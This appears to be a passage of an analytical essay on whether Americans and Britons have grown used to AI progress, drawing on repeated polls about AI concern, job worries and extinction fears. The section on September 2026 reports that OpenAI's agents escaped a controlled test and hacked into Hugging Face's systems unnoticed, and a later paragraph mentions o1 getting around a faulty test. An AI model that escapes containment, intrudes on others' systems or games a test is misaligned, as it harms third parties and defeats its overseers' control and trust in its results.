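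### When milestones come every week

In mathematics, milestones became so frequent in 2026 that few could stand out. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems were solved in about six months, or one every six days, mostly through AI. The previous record for a whole year was four. In mid-2025, AI had made headlines by winning gold at a mathematics contest for high-school students.

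On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. Ninety of the results were on problems that AI systems had ranked among the 500 most important in mathematics. Reading one result a day would take a mathematician just over a year, so most of these solutions had no chance of becoming news on their own.

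Mathematicians had not got used to AI's successes by then, even though the Navier–Stokes announcement had come only a month earlier. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began collecting their responses two days after the release. Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed like "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was "stunned" to find a favorite technique of his in the solutions to two very different problems. His response suggests that one result among many can still impress people if it touches their own work. But the site invited people to write in, so mathematicians who were indifferent are probably missing.

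People reacted to the release as a whole as well as to single results, so their reactions don't show whether each new proof drew less attention than the last.

No published series seems to count news stories, searches or social media posts in the same way after each major milestone, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Likes on individual posts are a poor substitute. Lifland and colleagues' forecast received about 320 likes and Cotra's article on Opus 4.6 about 110, but the two blogs have different subscribers. Naam's attack on the charts received about as many likes as Cotra's article.

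To build a useful series, researchers would have to follow the same newspapers throughout and measure AI stories as a share of all stories in the two weeks before and after each milestone. They would also need forecasts from before each milestone to show how surprising it was, and would have to separate alarmed coverage from enthusiastic coverage. Even this would be difficult for recent mathematics, because at a rate of one major problem solved every six days, the two weeks after any solution would usually include two more. Researchers could instead count all stories about AI and mathematics each week, but they could not tell how much attention any one result had drawn.

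## Public concern about AI in repeated surveys

Nobody has counted how much attention each AI milestone drew, but pollsters have asked Americans about their worries over AI for several years. Only questions repeated in the same words can show whether those worries have changed, and such questions are rare. Most surveys about AI cover a single point in time, according to Our World in Data, which publishes research on long-run trends.

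If people are getting used to AI progress, their concern should fall while AI keeps improving. Steady concern is harder to interpret, because people may be responding rationally to a trend they expected, or habituation may be offsetting new reasons to worry. If concern rises, habituation can't be the main influence on it, although it might still be slowing the rise.

### One jump, then a plateau

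Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage who were more concerned in each year:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
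| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Fourteen points of the 15-point increase came between 2022 and 2023. Pew ran the 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one the following summer. The overall figure has hardly moved since then. METR's longest measured time horizon rose from about an hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026, while Pew's figure went from 50% to 52%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

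The plateau may hide growing worry. A person who was uneasy in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times, because Pew offers no stronger one.

It also hides opposite movements by age. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The fall is the closest thing to habituation in Pew's data. Some of it comes from less worried people in their late forties aging into the older group. They replaced three of its 15 birth years, which would account for about two of the 12 points.

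Habituation should be strongest among the people who encounter AI most, but concern rose among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots. Although using ChatGPT calmed people in the British experiment, this rise makes it less likely that using AI generally has that effect. Young adults' concern may have risen because they have more working years ahead in which AI could affect their jobs.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew's 2021 question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the series is strictly comparable only from 2022. Leaving out 2021 changes little, since concern was only one point higher in 2022.

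### The same jump in Britain and in local government

British opinion also changed abruptly around the time of ChatGPT. The polling company YouGov had asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, only 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) found that this share rose by ten percentage points between February 2022 and 2023, and described the increase as sudden after six years of tracking.

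Local officials in the United States grew more pessimistic about AI over the same period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected a positive effect fell from 37% to 22%.

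Support for government regulation of AI also rose, from 56% to 74%. It increased by 25 points among Republicans, to 68%, and by nine points among Democrats, to 84%. Concern and support for action rose together, which does not always happen. Yet 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and most did not expect to have to make any in the next few years.

All three surveys fit the idea that a surprise raises concern, but ChatGPT was also a product that anyone could try, and it brought a wave of warnings. In 2023, leading AI researchers signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The surveys can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

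They thought further advances would probably bring more jumps in support for regulation. Pew's surveys show no second jump in public concern by June 2026, despite three more years of rapid progress. Pew measured a different attitude in a different group, so its results don't refute this prediction, but they suggest that a large advance is not enough to cause a jump.

### Fear of extinction fell and then returned

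YouGov has also repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) adds two more:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
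| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The ten-point fall up to late 2024 is too large to be due to chance, and it happened while AI was getting better. At the pace METR originally estimated, time horizons would have grown about sevenfold in those 20 months. This is the pattern habituation would produce, and no other repeated question about the general public fits it so well.

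However, concern may have been unusually high when the series started. Days before the April 2023 poll, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many AI researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Concern could have declined as that news faded, even among people who paid no attention to later progress. The cry-wolf effect may also have reduced concern, since more than a year and a half had passed without a catastrophe.

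The people most exposed to AI were the most concerned about it. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of everyone. Worried people may seek out information about AI, so these differences don't prove that exposure causes concern. Even if exposure had reduced their concern, they were still more concerned than everyone else.

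Concern then recovered to 43% by June 2025. That poll had a margin of error of about four points, and if March's was similar, the six-point rise only just exceeds what chance would normally produce. A real change is more likely given another YouGov result: the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Two successive increases in half a year look more like a gradual worsening of opinion than a response to one shock.

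### Whose jobs people worry about

Worry about jobs has followed all three patterns, depending on the question and the dates. The first two rows below come from YouGov's polls of American workers. The others ask about jobs in the whole country, and come from McClain and Park, Gallup (2026) and the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026):

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
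|---|---|---|
| Concerned about losing own job or hours to AI | 35%, July 2023 | 35%, June 2025 |
| AI will reduce jobs in own industry | 48%, August 2024 | 31%, June 2025 |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
| AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |

Quoted alone, the second row would suggest that people are calming down, and the last row would suggest the opposite. The rows may differ because people expect AI to take other people's jobs before their own. Timing may also explain the difference, since the data on both questions about workers' own situations end in June 2025, before most of the increases in the other rows.

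The share of people expecting AI to reduce jobs has not risen steadily in every survey. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. But the share did not fall on any question in the table about jobs nationwide, and the increases again include young adults. Gallup found that 75% of those aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce jobs, up from 62% a year earlier.

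### The warnings of September 2026

Polls in September 2026 reported a new rise in concern after several weeks of alarming news. OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that neither company knew at first. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%.

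Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes these events alongside a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17–20, in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the poll's margin of error was three points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about four, so the increase could be sampling error. The record is also less significant because the series was only six months old.

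Two other September polls, both by YouGov, had headlines about rising worry: *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The British poll followed a week of warnings about AI.

A fourth poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found no rise. 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. This doesn't contradict the other polls, because someone could take the warnings about extinction seriously without expecting harm in daily life. But it suggests that any rise in September was limited to some kinds of concern.

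The longer rise was also limited to some people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups saw the same three years of AI progress, so neither habituation nor progress alone explains why they diverged. People may be following politicians they trust, or liberals may have become less willing to trust the companies and the government in charge of AI.

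### Did people and incidents matter more than charts?

Focus groups suggest what changes minds. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to liberals and conservatives, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

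After the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became known, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it for the August groups. The risks that had seemed like speculation in July now struck people as real. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

This is weak evidence about the public as a whole. Focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, such as dropping the argument that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. The incident may therefore not be the only reason for the stronger reaction.

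Still, the reaction contrasts with the indifference that Scott Alexander described in 2024, after OpenAI's o1 got around a faulty test without harming anyone. In 2026, the agents broke into a real company, which made it harder to dismiss their behavior as a quirk of the test.

The incident doesn't explain the political split, though. It persuaded conservatives who had been unmoved by the executives' warnings, but the long-term rise in fear of extinction was among liberals. Perhaps few conservatives had heard of the incident by September. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) recalls that during a few weeks away from work, many people brought it up but did not know what to make of it. The warnings reached more people. Reuters reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

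Capability milestones, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, were also in the news that month. Lambert doubted that many Americans would care about the solution. Pollsters do not seem to have asked about it, so its effect on public concern is unknown.

Pew's surveys show little sign that the charts affected public concern. METR's result for Claude Mythos caused panic on Twitter in May 2026, but Pew's June figure was only two points higher than a year earlier. Pew asks only once a year, so it could have missed a brief rise in May.

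Charts could still affect public concern indirectly, through the people who issue warnings. Researchers at AI companies follow capability trends closely, and one who becomes alarmed can resign or speak to journalists. The public would then be reacting to a person whose fear came partly from a chart. It is not known whether charts influenced Coxon, but polls would not detect this kind of influence even if it were common.

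### Why polls from the same year disagree

Comparing answers to different questions can suggest a trend where there is none. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 30 points higher than YouGov's 43% from June 2025, but YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. A person can worry about a potential threat to survival while thinking that people would survive it.

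Another pair of polls seems to show concern falling, but the difference more likely comes from the questions and the people who answered them. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. A real fall would mean that Americans became less concerned over a summer in which AI agents hacked a company and a researcher resigned in protest. The share who chose "too slowly" also differed, at 2% in YouGov's poll and 8% in AP-NORC's.

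The autumn polls are more useful as single readings of what people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

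Roser compared five surveys to find out how much wording matters. Pew offers a middle answer, and in 2026, 37% of respondents chose it while 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or good, with no middle answer, and 34% expected more good. The negative shares were much closer, at 52% for Pew and 55% for Quinnipiac, so a middle answer seems to attract people who would otherwise be mildly positive. In all five surveys, more Americans were negative than positive.

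Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give very biased results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its exact percentages are less reliable than Pew's. Its trends are more reliable than its percentages as long as the bias stays about the same between polls.

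People can also express concern about almost anything when a pollster asks about it. In YouGov's 2023 survey on human extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same of an alien invasion.

### Concern without priority

An open question avoids this problem, because people have to think of AI themselves. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Answers about AI would fall under "Advancement of computers/technology". According to Gallup (2026), fewer than 0.5% of people gave an answer in this category in each month from January to July 2026, except April, when 1% did. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

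Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts the category that includes AI at 1% in August and September, or roughly 12 of the about 1,200 people in each poll. AI was still far from being a leading national issue. But the September poll began on the first of the month, so it may have missed much of the effect of that month's warnings. Gallup may also have counted a few people who fear AI under other headings, such as unemployment, though only 1% named unemployment in July.

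AI had almost no salience to lose, which matters for the claim that alarm has faded. Even if every American who names technology got used to AI tomorrow, Gallup's figure could only drop from 1% to zero. Low salience doesn't prove low concern either, since the environment, including climate change, also stood at 1% in July.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely did not list AI in their top two. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

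General questions about AI also combine different worries. One person may be more concerned than excited because a data center is raising local electricity bills, another because of a child's homework, and a third because they fear human extinction. If fear of extinction faded while anger about data centers grew, Pew's figure could stay at 52%.

None of these polls asked whether people had seen a capability chart, so they cannot show whether those who had were more or less worried. In one of them, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who have learned to expect a trend should not give that answer.
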